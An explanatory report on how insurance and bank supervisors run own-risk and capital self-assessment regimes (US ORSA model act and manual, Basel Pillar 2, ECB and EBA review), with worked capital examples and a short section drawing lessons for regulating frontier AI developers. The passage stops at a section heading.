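# Risk self-assessment regimes for insurers and banks outside EU insurance law, and their lessons for frontier AI

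## What a regulatory self-assessment is and where the idea came from

Many countries require insurers and banks to examine their own risks, judge whether they could absorb the losses, and report the result to a supervisor, the public authority that oversees a firm's financial soundness. Insurers usually call the exercise an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Banks call theirs an internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), a name Australia uses for insurers too. Both exercises focus on capital, which is the value of what a firm owns minus what it owes. An insurer with $11bn of assets and $10bn of obligations has $1bn of capital, so it can lose up to $1bn and still pay everyone in full.

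Capital rules are older than self-assessment. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum in which bank supervisors agree common standards, set minimum capital for internationally active banks at 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. *Basel II* (2004) kept that minimum. Insurance supervisors have their own formulas. Self-assessment leaves such minimums in place and adds a judgement about whether the minimum is enough for the particular firm.

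### Why supervisors ask the firm

A formula has to serve hundreds of firms, so it fits a typical firm best. European insurance supervisors conceded in 2008 that a standard formula "is not tailored to the individual risk situation of a specific undertaking". *Keeping the "O" in ORSA* (Shepherd, Shaw and colleagues, 2017), written by risk officers at insurers in the London market, quotes this passage with approval. In British life insurance, for example, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, had calibrated its prescribed tests to a well-run, well-diversified model firm with fairly simple exposures, according to the FRC's *GN46* (2004), a guidance note for actuaries. A real insurer might sell a different mix of policies, carry a risk that the model firm lacked, or have fewer ways of responding in a crisis.

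Banks' business models also vary too much for uniform rules to capture, as IFLR's *PRIMER* on the Basel rules explains. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current text on the subject, *Supervisory review process*, lists what the minimum capital formula misses. The formula only partly covers some risks, such as a heavy concentration of lending. It leaves out the losses a bank can suffer on its ordinary loans and deposits when interest rates move, and it does not account for the business cycle.

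The firm also understands its risks better than its supervisor does, because it wrote the contracts and knows what it plans to sell next year. Supervisors hope the exercise will change how managers behave. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance supervisors coordinate, describes the aim as getting management to anticipate capital needs and act early. Extra capital may not be the right response. If an insurer finds a weak control, GN46 lets it repair the control instead of holding capital against it indefinitely.

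The people who know most about a firm's risks work for the firm, and because capital is expensive, the firm gains when its own estimate of those risks is low. Anyone who designs a self-assessment regime has to decide how far to trust those employees.

### From a list of risks to a supervisor's review

A self-assessment grows out of enterprise risk management, the practice of identifying, measuring and controlling all of a firm's risks together instead of department by department. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary global body, uses its Insurance Core Principles to set out what an insurer should do. It last revised them in December 2024. Under the *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, an insurer begins by identifying every material risk it can reasonably foresee. The list must include at least insurance losses, defaults by borrowers and other counterparties,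 market movements, concentrations of risk, operational failures and cash shortages, plus any risk from belonging to a group.

The insurer then measures each risk as a combination of likelihood and cost. This is fairly routine for car insurance, where claims records are plentiful. Rare catastrophes leave little data and need another method, and damage to reputation may be impossible to quantify. For such cases the IAIS accepts a qualitative judgement, and it recommends that the insurer state in its assessment which risks it could quantify and which it could not.

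The firm then runs stress tests, in which it changes one assumption, such as share prices or the death rate, and works out the effect on its finances. In a scenario analysis, it changes several assumptions together. In a reverse stress test, it assumes it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure.

The firm compares the resulting losses with its capital. It measures how much capital it needs in two ways, by the supervisor's requirement and by its own estimate, called economic capital. That estimate reflects the firm's plans and its risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take on. The two amounts may differ, and the IAIS expects an insurer to be able to explain why. The comparison typically covers the next three to five years. The firm cannot assume that it will be able to raise new capital when losses arrive, because in a stressed market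 investors may supply good-quality capital only to insurers that are already strong.

The board and senior management are responsible for the whole assessment. The firm documents its calculations, conclusions and plans for action, then sends a report to the supervisor. Shepherd and colleagues say their boards engaged best with a short document, but the British supervisor and Lloyd's, the insurance market in which their firms operate, kept asking for more detail. Shepherd and colleagues complained that the result could feel like the firm's own data arranged according to somebody else's approach. They wanted short board reports with appendices for the supervisor.

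After a firm files its report, some supervisors read it and ask questions, while others respond with a capital figure of their own.

### An example in which one assumption decides the verdict

Suppose an insurer has $1,000m of capital. Its stress tests suggest it could lose $500m from a hurricane, $400m from a fall in financial markets and $300m from claims on old liability policies. These losses add up to $1,200m, which is more than its capital.

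Adding them up assumes that all three arrive at once, and GN46 did not ask insurers to hold capital for every worst outcome together. Where risks are largely independent and roughly follow a bell curve, it allowed the square root of the summed squares:

√(500² + 400² + 300²) = √500,000 ≈ 707

On that basis the insurer needs about $707m and passes with $293m to spare.

Between these two answers lies a range. Let every pair of risks have the same correlation ρ, a number that here runs from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for risks that move in lockstep. The requirement in millions of dollars becomes

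√(500,000 + 940,000ρ)

where 940,000 is twice the sum of the products of each pair of losses. A correlation of 0.5 gives about $985m, and the insurer scrapes through. At 0.6 it needs about $1,032m and fails. The verdict flips at roughly 0.53, although the hurricane, the market fall, the old claims and the capital have all stayed the same.

GN46 cautioned that a firm may need to assume a higher correlation in extreme conditions than past data show, because some relationships appear only then. The IAIS gives the example of catastrophes and market movements, which show no strong link in normal times but could become more correlated under stress. A supervisor who receives only a final ratio cannot see what the firm assumed about these correlations. The NAIC also cautions that one aggregate ratio may hide which risks drive the need for capital. Its next guidance update, due in December 2026, is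 to clarify that insurers should summarise what each main category of risk contributes to that need.

Firms had other choices to make besides correlation. The FSA asked for enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, or 99.5% confidence over one year, but it let firms use a longer period with a lower confidence level where that suited their business. GN46 called for careful justification of any level below (100 − 0.5N)% over N years, which is 95% over ten years. Firms also had to judge how well their managers would react to trouble. David Strachan, who led the FSA's insurance work, complained in a speech that some firms had made no allowance for the underwriting cycle, the swing between good and bad years for premiums, because they expected managers to cut sales in time to eliminate the risk (Canadian Underwriter, *British insurers underestimating capital*, 2005).

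### From bank rules to insurance law

Bank supervisors agreed internationally on self-assessment in June 2004, five years after their first proposals. Basel II has three pillars: minimum capital requirements, supervisory review, and market discipline through public disclosure. Under Pillar 2, a bank assesses its own capital needs and a supervisor reviews that assessment. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision called it critical that this process accompany the minimum requirements.

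Britain introduced a similar arrangement for insurers, the Individual Capital Adequacy Standards, on 1 January 2005. Each insurer calculated the capital it needed, and the FSA replied with its own figure. Insurers seem to have accepted this fairly readily. In a trade association's survey of 24 general insurers, firms saw benefits but wanted better dialogue with the FSA (Insurance Journal, 2006).

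The first round of reviews showed how far the FSA's capital figures differed from insurers' own. General insurers put their capital needs at £14bn and the FSA added £1.8bn, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*. Risk.net's *UK insurers well prepared for Solvency II* reports that the FSA's figure averaged 114% of the firm's own, with most between 100% and 110%. So most firms came close to the FSA's view and a minority fell well short. This shows that the FSA's figures were generally higher, but not that they were more accurate, which only later losses could have tested.

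In October 2007 the IAIS, the international insurance standard-setter, took up the idea in its *Guidance Paper on Enterprise Risk Management for Capital Adequacy and Solvency Purposes*. The paper already used the name ORSA and asked insurers of every size to perform one. The IAIS wrote that the ORSA's main purpose was to inform the board and senior management, though the supervisor might also find the output useful. The paper had no legal force, but the EU later made the ORSA binding through Solvency II, its insurance law. EU supervisors had first circulated preliminary requirements in May 2008, according to EIOPA's *Final Report CP08 ORSA*.

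NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, from a US insurance trade association, traces the American version back through Solvency II to the British regime. The US motive was different. In 2008 the insurance group AIG was in severe distress after losses at a London-based non-insurance unit, and state supervisors concluded that they needed to see risk and capital across whole groups. The NAIC introduced its ORSA in November 2011 and on 12 September 2012 adopted a model act, a template statute for the states to enact. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted at the time that the NAIC also expected the act to help make US regulation equivalent to Solvency II. Insurers filed the first reports in 2015, and the NAIC now estimates that they file about 300 a year, about 200 of them from groups.

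Other countries introduced their own versions in the same years. Shepherd and colleagues date Bermuda's to the end of 2011, Australia's to 2013 and Switzerland's to July 2015.

| Regime | Legal form | Who files | How often | Who sees the report | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Model act, enacted state by state | Insurers with $500m or more of yearly premium; groups with $1bn or more | Yearly; new assessment after a significant change in risk | Board and state commissioner, who may share it in confidence with other supervisors | Request supporting documents, use the report in regulatory action, fine late filers |
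| International insurance standard | Voluntary standard for national supervisors to apply | Insurers and insurance groups | Regularly, and after a significant change in risk | Board and supervisor | Require better risk management |
| Basel Pillar 2 | International standard for national authorities to apply | Banks | Regularly; no single interval | Board and supervisor | Require capital above the minimum; intervene early |
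| Bermuda | National rules | Commercial insurers and groups | Yearly | Board and supervisor | Raise required capital |
| Switzerland | Ordinance and supervisor's circular | Insurers, groups and conglomerates | Yearly | Board and supervisor | Order protective measures |
| Australia | Binding standards from the supervisor | Insurers | Yearly | Board and supervisor | Raise required capital |
| Britain | Supervisor's rules and guidance | Insurers | Yearly, and after a material change | Board and supervisor | Set a higher capital figure |

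### The question for AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, share the features that led financial supervisors to adopt self-assessment. They know their systems better than outsiders do, no accepted formula measures the risk, and they have an interest in a reassuring answer. Some recent AI laws begin to require developers to assess their own risks and report to a supervisor. Drafters of such laws could borrow from two decades of financial practice, but not all of it would transfer. An insurer can compare its possible losses with its capital because both are amounts of money, while AI developers have no agreed quantity to compare their risks with.

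They would also find that financial supervisors disagree on five points. The first is confidentiality, including whether shielding a report from courts and the public makes firms more candid. The second is whether firms should assess themselves on a fixed yearly date or whenever they make an acquisition or launch a new product. The third is how hard to challenge a firm's assumptions, and the fourth is which companies in a group the assessment must cover and who supervises the whole group. The fifth is uniform adoption, which remains difficult because a model act binds only in the states that enact it and an international standard has no force until national authorities apply it.

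## The American view: the report belongs to the insurer

In the United States, an ORSA is the insurer's own work, and the state supervisor receives a summary of it. The NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), or Model Act #505, defines an ORSA as "a confidential internal assessment". The act leaves the contents of the summary to the ORSA Guidance Manual, which the NAIC can revise every year. Both documents give the insurer wide freedom to decide which risks matter and how to measure them.

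### The case for an assessment the insurer owns

An insurer's managers already measure risk to decide which policies to sell, what to invest in and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. A summary of that work shows a supervisor how they run the company. If the supervisor prescribes the tables instead, staff must produce figures that no manager uses. The company can send its directors this report, which no longer informs them because it was written for the regulator, or it can write them a separate paper, which means the supervisor no longer sees what they see.

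US insurers made similar arguments in July 2026, after the NAIC proposed asking them for more detail about capital. Their letters are in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026). NAMIC wrote that "a key benefit of ORSA is the 'Own' part", and that the filing is meaningful only if insurers have flexibility and decision-making authority. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, warned that a standardised presentation "may obscure important company-specific context". It did not want insurers to have to build a new capital framework, or split up their capital by risk, solely for the summary report.

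The NAIC accepts much of this. In the December 2026 edition of the manual (NAIC, *Financial Condition (E) Committee*, 2026), it tells insurers to base the report on their internal risk reporting and to keep it consistent with what senior management or the board receives. An insurer may still adapt the format for its supervisor, and its board papers may differ in detail.

US supervisors can allow this flexibility partly because they get standardised figures elsewhere. Risk-based capital (RBC) is a formula that sets minimum capital for each insurer. Since 2020 the NAIC has also had a group capital calculation, which adds up the capital of the companies in a group by a uniform method. Neither projects capital over the period of the business plan, so an ORSA that repeated them would add little.

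The evidence for the insurers' argument is mostly testimony from companies that would have to pay for the extra reporting. Shepherd and colleagues, the London risk officers, made a similar complaint about Britain, but they also worked for insurers. The mechanism is still plausible, and the NAIC wrote its law as if the argument were true.

### What Model Act #505 requires

Section 3 of the act requires an insurer to maintain a risk management framework to identify, assess, monitor, manage and report on its material risks. A group can maintain one framework for all its insurers.

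Section 4 requires an ORSA at least once a year and whenever the insurer's risks change significantly. The process must be comparable to the one in the manual. Because the act refers to the current version of the manual, the NAIC can change what it expects of insurers without asking each legislature for a new law. Changes take effect on 1 January of the year after the NAIC adopts them.

Under Section 5, a commissioner can request a summary report no more than once a year. An insurer that belongs to a group must file one without a request if the commissioner is the group's lead supervisor. An insurer may reuse a report it has written for another state or a foreign supervisor, provided the information is comparable and in English. The chief risk officer, or another executive who oversees risk management, must sign the report.

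Section 6 exempts an insurer only if it has less than $500m of annual premium and its group has less than $1bn. Premium here means what the insurer collects worldwide from policyholders and for reinsuring other insurers outside its group, minus the premium on business it passes to the federal crop and flood programmes.

An insurer with $300m of premium in a group with $1.2bn therefore gets no exemption, and the group's report or reports must cover every insurer in the group. An insurer with $600m in a group with $800m needs to file a report only for itself, but it must still complete the part on group capital under the manual.

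An insurer that outgrows the exemption gets time to prepare its first report. If it crosses the threshold in 2026, that report covers 2027 and is due by the end of 2028, or on the state's own filing date that year. So a fast-growing insurer could write two more years of business before its supervisor sees an assessment.

Commissioners can make exceptions to the thresholds in both directions. An insurer above them can apply for a waiver based on unique circumstances, such as the type of business it writes or its ownership structure. A commissioner can also order an exempt insurer to maintain a risk management framework, conduct an ORSA and file a report. The commissioner can do this if the insurer's capital has fallen to the first level at which supervisors intervene under RBC, if the insurer meets a legal standard for hazardous financial condition, or if the commissioner otherwise judges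 it to be troubled. An ORSA ordered at that stage comes late, because the exercise is meant to anticipate trouble. But the commissioner can also order one based on unique circumstances, including a request from a federal agency or a foreign supervisor. The manual adds concern about a rapidly growing concentration of risk to these circumstances.

Section 7 requires the insurer to keep its supporting documents and produce them on request. Section 8 makes the report confidential. Section 9 contains the only penalty, a fine for each day that a report is late without just cause. The NAIC left the daily amount and the maximum blank for each state to fill in. The commissioner must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine, and can reduce it if it would cause financial hardship.

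The act does not base capital requirements on the report, so an insurer that concludes it needs $800m does not have that figure imposed as its legal minimum. The manual describes the group's figure as the capital it needs to achieve its business objectives and cautions against treating that figure as a trigger for regulatory action. Section 9 allows daily fines for late reports, but the act sets no penalty for a poor assessment.

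An insurer can still face consequences for poor work, because the commissioner may use the report in regulatory action under other laws. The report also helps the commissioner decide how deeply to examine the insurer. Under the manual, insurers whose risk management suits their risks may receive a lighter examination. This gives insurers a reason to do the work well, but also to make their frameworks look better than they are.

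### The three parts of the report

In the first part, the insurer describes its risk management framework: its governance, how it identifies and ranks risks, its risk appetite and limits, its controls, and how information reaches decision-makers. The manual asks for these features "if present", so an insurer without a formal statement of risk appetite does not have to write one for the filing, but the commissioner can treat the gap as a weakness.

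In the second part, the insurer assesses the size of each material risk in normal and stressed conditions. A Missouri insurance department letter published by the NAIC illustrates the difference using loss reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for unpaid claims. Most insurers hold the average of the possible outcomes, which is the normal case. A stressed case might be the amount that claims have only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the average is $1bn and the stressed figure is $1.2bn, the stress costs the insurer $200m of capital. An insurer without a model for this could describe perhaps ten scenarios, from the most likely to a very bad shock, and estimate the loss in each. Like the IAIS, the manual allows a qualitative judgement for risks that are hard to measure.

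The manual prescribes no stresses for this part. State supervisors "do not believe there is a standard set of stress conditions" that every insurer should test, because each has its own mix of risks. A hurricane that could ruin a Florida home insurer would barely affect a company selling annuities in Ohio. But this lets an insurer choose a mild stress, and two insurers with similar business can report results that aren't comparable. For individual insurers, the commissioner may comment on the severity of a stress and the assumptions behind it, and can specify some settings in the insurer's economic model.

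Some people who file or read the reports would like more direction. In the survey responses included in NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026), one respondent asked whether regulators wanted to see specific scenarios. Another, apparently a state supervisor, had received risk descriptions ranging from just the words "interest rate risk" to full narratives. Even the ACLI, which defends flexibility, asked in June 2026 for more examples of controls and capital breakdowns. Bruce Jenson of the NAIC replied that regulators are careful with examples to avoid being overly prescriptive.

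In a recent, separate solvency regulation, California's supervisor names risks that every insurer must consider, whereas the manual lets each insurer draw up its own list. According to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026), insurers there will have to assess how climate risks, artificial intelligence, cyber threats and other challenges could affect them financially.

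The third part of the report compares the capital the insurer has with the capital it needs, for the whole group, now and over the period of its business plan. The insurer chooses the measure. It can run its own model and hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, or aim for a multiple of its RBC requirement. It must explain its choice, including which risks it modelled, over what period, and how independent it assumed losses in different areas would be. It must also avoid counting the same capital twice when a parent company and its subsidiary both rely on it. If the plan shows a shortfall, the insurer describes how it will respond, for example by raising capital or changing the plan.

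The manual gives the largest groups less freedom. It sets extra expectations for internationally active insurance groups, which collect premiums in at least three countries, collect at least 10% of their premiums outside their home country, and have at least $50bn of assets or $10bn of annual premium. Such a group should present an economic capital model covering all its material risks, along with reverse stress tests and tests of whether it could run short of cash. It should also have its framework reviewed at least every three years by people who have no part in running it. The NAIC drew these expectations largely from the international standard, and they depart somewhat from the idea that an insurer simply reports what it already does.

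### How the 2025 and 2026 editions changed the manual

The December 2025 edition was the first revision since 2022. Its cover memo from the NAIC lists four main changes:

- A group's lead supervisor may request and check figures for international premium, since these can push the group over the $1bn threshold.
- The report must cover captives, which are insurers that a company or group of companies sets up to insure its own risks.
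- The manual spells out when an insurer that outgrows the exemption must first file.
- In judging a group's capital, an insurer should consider whether the group can service its debts as well as how much it owes.

These changes mostly settle who and what the report covers. The 2026 revisions went further into the insurer's own analysis and met more resistance. The NAIC's ORSA subgroup and its parent working group approved them unanimously on 23 July, and the Financial Condition Committee adopted the working group's report on 14 August. Under the act's timetable, the revisions should apply from 1 January 2027.

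The new text sets out the core questions an insurer should answer in its report: what its main risks are, how large they are, what controls are in place, and how much capital the risks require compared with what the insurer has. Insurers should now describe general controls in the first part of the report and controls on particular risks in the second. The NAIC removed the phrase "high-level summary" from its instructions for both parts after a survey respondent complained that some insurers had read it as permission to leave things out. It also made changes on state filing dates and confirmed that large international groups may use the group capital calculation to report their regulatory capital.

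The most contested change is to the third part of the report, where an insurer should now summarise how each material risk contributes to its total capital need, both today and over its business plan. The ACLI objected that life insurers hold policies for decades and plan around total capital, so dividing the total among risks would be "an artificial exercise".

The ACLI has a point about the arithmetic. Take the insurer from the previous section, which needs about $707m if its possible losses from a hurricane ($500m), financial markets ($400m) and old liability claims ($300m) are unrelated. There are several reasonable ways to work out the hurricane's share:

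| Method | Hurricane's share of the $707m |
|---|---|
| Divide the total in proportion to each loss | $295m |
| Divide it in proportion to the square of each loss, as the formula combines them | $354m |
| Count only the capital the insurer would save by dropping hurricane cover | $207m |

An insurer that does not already use one of these methods would have to pick one for the report, and its choice could make the hurricane look nearly twice as important or half as important.

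Mike Yanacheak, the Iowa supervisor who co-chairs the subgroup, replied that insurers could keep their own measure of capital. Such measures already combine separate categories of risk, he noted, and a supervisor learns much more from the result when it is clear which risks are using up the capital. The final wording also moved towards the insurers. The draft had asked for the capital "allocated to" each risk, while the adopted text asks how each risk "contributes to" the total. An insurer can apparently satisfy this by listing what each risk would need by itself and then subtracting one amount for diversification, the saving that comes from risks not all striking at once. A training presentation that the NAIC published with the revisions uses this layout for an example insurer:

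| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 678 | 850 |
| Financial markets | 468 | 455 |
| Reserves for past claims | 728 | 835 |
| Underwriting of new policies | 625 | 721 |
| Credit | 58 | 50 |
| Sum of the above | 2,557 | 2,911 |
| Diversification | −895 | −1,164 |
| Operational risk | 199 | 210 |
| Capital needed | 1,861 | 1,956 |
| Capital available | 2,777 | 2,485 |
| Excess capital | 916 | 529 |

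The individual risks grew by 354 between the two years, but the total need rose by only 95, mainly because the insurer raised its deduction for diversification from 35% of the sum to 40%. At 35%, it would have needed about 2,102 in the second year, and its excess would have been about 383 instead of 529. There may be a good reason for the larger deduction, but a supervisor who received only the totals would not know to ask about it.

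The subgroup refused the trade associations' other main requests on this point. The ACLI wanted the breakdown only from insurers that already use one internally, and NAMIC wanted "may" in place of "should". The subgroup did remove a remark that some insurers send a copy with tracked changes, which both associations feared would draw attention to trivial edits. On balance, the revision still lets insurers choose their own method but requires them to show more of the result.

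### What the signature attests

The chief risk officer's signature is the act's main safeguard against a report that bears no relation to how the company works. The officer attests to only two things, "to the best of his/her belief and knowledge": that the insurer applies the risk management process described in the report, and that the board, or an appropriate committee of it, has received a copy.

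Suppose the chief risk officer of the insurer with the hurricane exposure assumes that its three risks are unrelated. The officer states this assumption in the report and concludes that the company has enough capital. The company does use this method and the board has a copy of the report, so the officer can sign honestly. If the risks turn out to be strongly correlated, the company will have too little capital, even though everything the officer attested was true.

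The statement about the board is just as limited. The officer attests only that directors received the report, not that they read it, discussed it, agreed with it or changed a decision because of it. This is a problem for the insurers' argument, which depends on the report being useful to the board. In 2026 NAMIC asked the NAIC to let officers attest that the report "is being provided" to the board, since board approval and filing dates do not always match, but the NAIC kept "has been provided".

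The signature still gives the supervisor some assurance that the methods an insurer describes are real. An executive who signs a description of a process the insurer does not use has made a false statement under their own name. However, the act sets no specific penalty for this, and one respondent to the NAIC survey reported that companies had left the signature out in recent years. The 2026 edition adds a two-sentence sample attestation for insurers to copy.

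A commissioner has to examine the work behind the report to find out whether its conclusions are right. State supervisors do not approve an insurer's capital model in advance, but they can request the documents behind it, test the controls and have the insurer's staff explain the process.

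## The Basel view: the bank's assessment opens a decision by the supervisor

Under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, a supervisor who has reviewed a bank's ICAAP may set a capital requirement above both the bank's own figure and the standard formula's. The US model act gives a commissioner no power to raise an insurer's minimum capital based on its ORSA.

### Why an assessment might need a consequence

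Suppose a bank's risk staff conclude that it should hold another €1bn of capital. The bank would have to raise €1bn more from shareholders and could reduce its borrowing by the same amount. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and lenders charge 4%, the bank's managers will see the change as costing €60m a year. If nobody outside the bank can act on the finding, the managers can save that money by asking for a new estimate with more optimistic assumptions.

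An honest bank may also set its capital target too low. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose at most what they invested, and depositors, other banks and taxpayers may bear the rest. A bank that works out what is best for its shareholders has little reason to count the others' losses.

The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) writes in its guide to the ICAAP that banks in the financial crisis had to rebuild their capital when it was hardest to do so, partly because they had assessed their risks badly beforehand. A supervisor who acts on an early assessment can ask for capital while investors are still willing to supply it.

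But a higher estimate may now lead to a higher requirement, which gives the bank a new reason to understate its estimate. The supervisor therefore needs an independent way to check the figure, and much of the European procedure exists to provide one. Economists have used bank data to test whether this kind of supervision changes how banks behave.

### Four principles, one of them for the bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision divides the work under Pillar 2 into four principles:

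1. Banks should have a process for assessing how much capital their risks require, and a strategy for maintaining it.
2. Supervisors should review that assessment and strategy, and act if the result does not satisfy them.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to hold more than the minimum, and should be able to require it.
4. Supervisors should intervene early, before capital falls below what the bank's risks require, and should demand rapid remedies if it does.

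The bank's managers remain responsible for having enough capital, even after the supervisor's review. The Committee does not want supervisors to manage banks, so it tells them to concentrate on the quality of risk management and controls. It also wants a detailed review of each bank's analysis, because an error in method can greatly change the result. These two instructions are hard to reconcile in practice, because a supervisor who rejects a bank's correlation assumption has begun to decide how the bank should measure its risks.

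The third principle rests partly on practical reasons, which the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee's host) publishes with the standard. A bank's capital ratio changes with its business, and raising capital quickly can be expensive. Falling below the minimum may also break the law and force the supervisor to act.

Under the fourth principle, supervisors can monitor the bank more closely, restrict its dividends, require a recovery plan or make it raise capital immediately. They can also require extra capital temporarily while a bank fixes a problem. For example, a bank with poor loan records may need two years to build a better system, and the supervisor can remove the extra requirement once that system works.

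### What a bank prepares for the ECB

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. EU law requires these banks to have an ICAAP, and the ECB's guide, which is not binding, explains what the ECB expects an ICAAP to contain.

The bank starts with a risk inventory, which it updates at least once a year and whenever a new product or business makes it out of date. It decides for itself what counts as a material risk and how to categorize risks. It has to list each risk before taking account of any protection against it. A bank that uses derivatives to hedge its interest rate risk, for instance, must still list that risk. The bank then assesses how well the hedge works and whether it brings new risks, such as the failure of the firm on the other side of the contract. For every material risk, the bank must either set capital aside or record why it has not.

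The bank next examines its capital in two ways. In what the ECB calls the normative perspective, the bank checks whether it will meet its legal ratios and other supervisory demands over the coming years. In the economic perspective, it sets accounting rules aside and checks whether the real value of what it owns, minus what it owes, is enough to cover its risks.

A bank's economic value and its legal ratios can show very different losses from the same event. In one of the ECB's examples, a rise in interest rates of two percentage points reduces a bank's economic value by €100m. The loss reaches the accounts gradually, as profits fall by €15m in the first year, €13m in the second and €10m in the third, so a bank that looked only at its legal ratios would see €38m of it within three years. But if the bank looked only at economic value, it might miss the year in which its ratio came closest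 to the legal limit.

The ECB therefore expects each view to inform the other. If a bank's three-year plan includes a stock market crash that would cause heavy losses, but its economic model relies on data from calm years, the bank should correct the model or hold extra capital against the gap.

The projections cover at least three years, in a baseline case and in adverse scenarios designed around the bank's own weaknesses. The ECB (2026), in a separate clarification on what banks submit, expects the adverse case to be at least as severe as official forecasters' downside cases. This limits a bank's freedom to choose a mild stress, whereas the US insurance manual largely leaves the severity to the insurer. If the bank assumes it will sell a business or issue shares in response to trouble, it has to estimate the effect of each action and explain why that action would be feasible in the scenario.

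The board then signs a capital adequacy statement of about fifteen pages. It defines what the board considers adequate capital, reports the main figures from both views, lists planned actions and identifies the main weaknesses of the ICAAP. Signing this statement commits directors to much more than signing a US ORSA summary does, because the board gives its own judgement that the capital is enough and explains why.

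Finally, the bank supplies evidence that it uses the results. The ECB wants to see them reflected in decisions about pay, loan pricing, individual loans, the division of capital between business lines, and dividends. Banks should also talk to their supervisors before they announce a material change in dividend policy. A bank could select the decisions that make its process look influential, but a supervisor who also has the minutes of its meetings can check some of them.

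The file is due by 15 March each year, and the bank sends new or substantially revised documents as it adopts them. A bank can send the documents it already uses, with an index, instead of writing a special report. It must also complete a standard template using its internal figures, and the ECB tells banks not to change or invent numbers to fill it. This partly addresses the US insurers' complaint that standardised reporting produces figures no manager uses. The bank still has the extra work of reconciling its own estimates with the legal formula, risk by risk, and showing how much of each difference comes from causes such as a higher confidence level.

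### From the bank's file to a capital requirement

The supervisor uses the file in the SREP, its regular review of the whole bank. The SREP also covers the business model, governance and controls, and the risk of running short of cash. Supervisors score each area from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The average overall score for banks supervised by the ECB improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, according to the consultancy iason.

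The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, writes the common method for these reviews. Under the EBA's *Guidelines for common procedures and methodologies for the supervisory review and evaluation* (2026), the supervisor first decides whether the bank's calculations are reliable enough to use. It applies four tests:

- **Granular:** the bank breaks its estimate down by type of risk instead of giving one total.
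- **Credible:** the method captures the risk it claims to measure, and the bank's strategy and risk appetite are consistent with it.
- **Understandable:** the bank explains its main assumptions, including correlations, and where its models are most likely to fail. The EBA rules out a "black box" calculation.
- **Comparable:** the bank states its time horizon and confidence level, so that the supervisor can adjust the figure and set it beside those of other banks.

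The first test settles for banks the issue that US life insurers disputed in 2026, when they resisted dividing their capital need among risks.

The supervisor also compares the bank's figure with its own benchmark for the same risk. If the bank's calculation is unreliable or missing, the benchmark carries more weight. The supervisor then works out the add-on, known as the Pillar 2 requirement, one risk at a time:

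add-on = sum over all risks of (capital considered adequate − minimum already required for that risk) + any temporary amount for weak controls or models

No term in the sum can be negative. If the formula requires €0.4bn too much for a bank's mortgages, the bank cannot use the excess to cover a different risk that the formula misses.

Supervisors may count diversification within one type of risk, such as lending spread over several countries, but not between types. Under this rule, the insurer with the hurricane exposure would need $1,200m instead of $707m. The rule protects against correlations that appear only in a crisis, and it stops banks from choosing an assumption that suits them. But it also requires as much capital from a bank whose risks are unrelated as from one whose risks move together.

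### An example: €1bn becomes €1.8bn

Take a bank with €100bn of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a €100m loan with a 50% weight counts as €50m. Under the 8% minimum the bank needs €8bn. Its ICAAP identifies another €1bn for risks that the formula does not cover, and the supervisor sets an add-on of €1.8bn. The difference could arise like this:

| | Bank's estimate | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
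| Loans concentrated in a few industries | €0.5bn | €0.7bn |
| Interest rates on ordinary loans and deposits | €0.6bn | €0.6bn |
| Shortfall in the staff pension fund | €0.2bn | €0.2bn |
| Diversification between these risks | −€0.3bn | not allowed |
| Weak controls | not included | €0.3bn |
| **Total** | **€1.0bn** | **€1.8bn** |

The supervisor accepts two of the bank's three estimates. It replaces the first because the bank treated hotels and airlines as unrelated industries, although both lose business when people stop travelling. The €0.3bn for weak controls is meant to be temporary, and the EBA allows it only where other measures have failed or would not be enough.

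The bank's binding requirement is now €9.8bn. EU law adds buffers on top. A bank can run these down in bad times, but the law then limits its dividends and bonuses. If this bank has only the standard buffer of 2.5%, that adds €2.5bn.

The supervisor also considers a stress test. Suppose the test shows that the bank's capital ratio would fall by four percentage points in a severe recession. The standard buffer covers 2.5 points of that fall, which leaves 1.5 points, or €1.5bn. The supervisor can adjust this figure, for example if the bank has credible plans to limit its losses. It then communicates the result as Pillar 2 guidance, which is capital that it expects the bank to hold but does not legally require.

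| Layer | Amount | Running total | If the bank falls below the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | €8.0bn | €8.0bn | Breach of the basic capital rule |
| Pillar 2 requirement | €1.8bn | €9.8bn | Breach of a binding requirement |
| Standard buffer | €2.5bn | €12.3bn | Limits on dividends and bonuses |
| Pillar 2 guidance | €1.5bn | €13.8bn | Bank notifies the supervisor and revises its capital plan |

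The layers fit together. If the bank starts with €13.8bn, and the recession costs it €4bn while its risk-weighted assets stay the same, it ends with €9.8bn and still meets its binding requirement. (The example treats all capital as alike. In practice, the guidance calls for common equity, the most dependable kind, while some of the requirement can take other forms.)

The guidance is not fully optional. If a bank repeatedly fails to meet it, the EBA tells the supervisor to impose a binding requirement within two years of the breach, unless the supervisor has allowed the bank to operate below the guidance because of economic conditions or the bank's circumstances.

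Actual figures are similar. For 2026, iason puts the average Pillar 2 requirement for banks the ECB supervises at about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, and total requirements and guidance at 15.6%. The example bank's total of 13.8% is lower partly because it has no buffers for systemic importance or the credit cycle.

### How Britain and the United States divide the work

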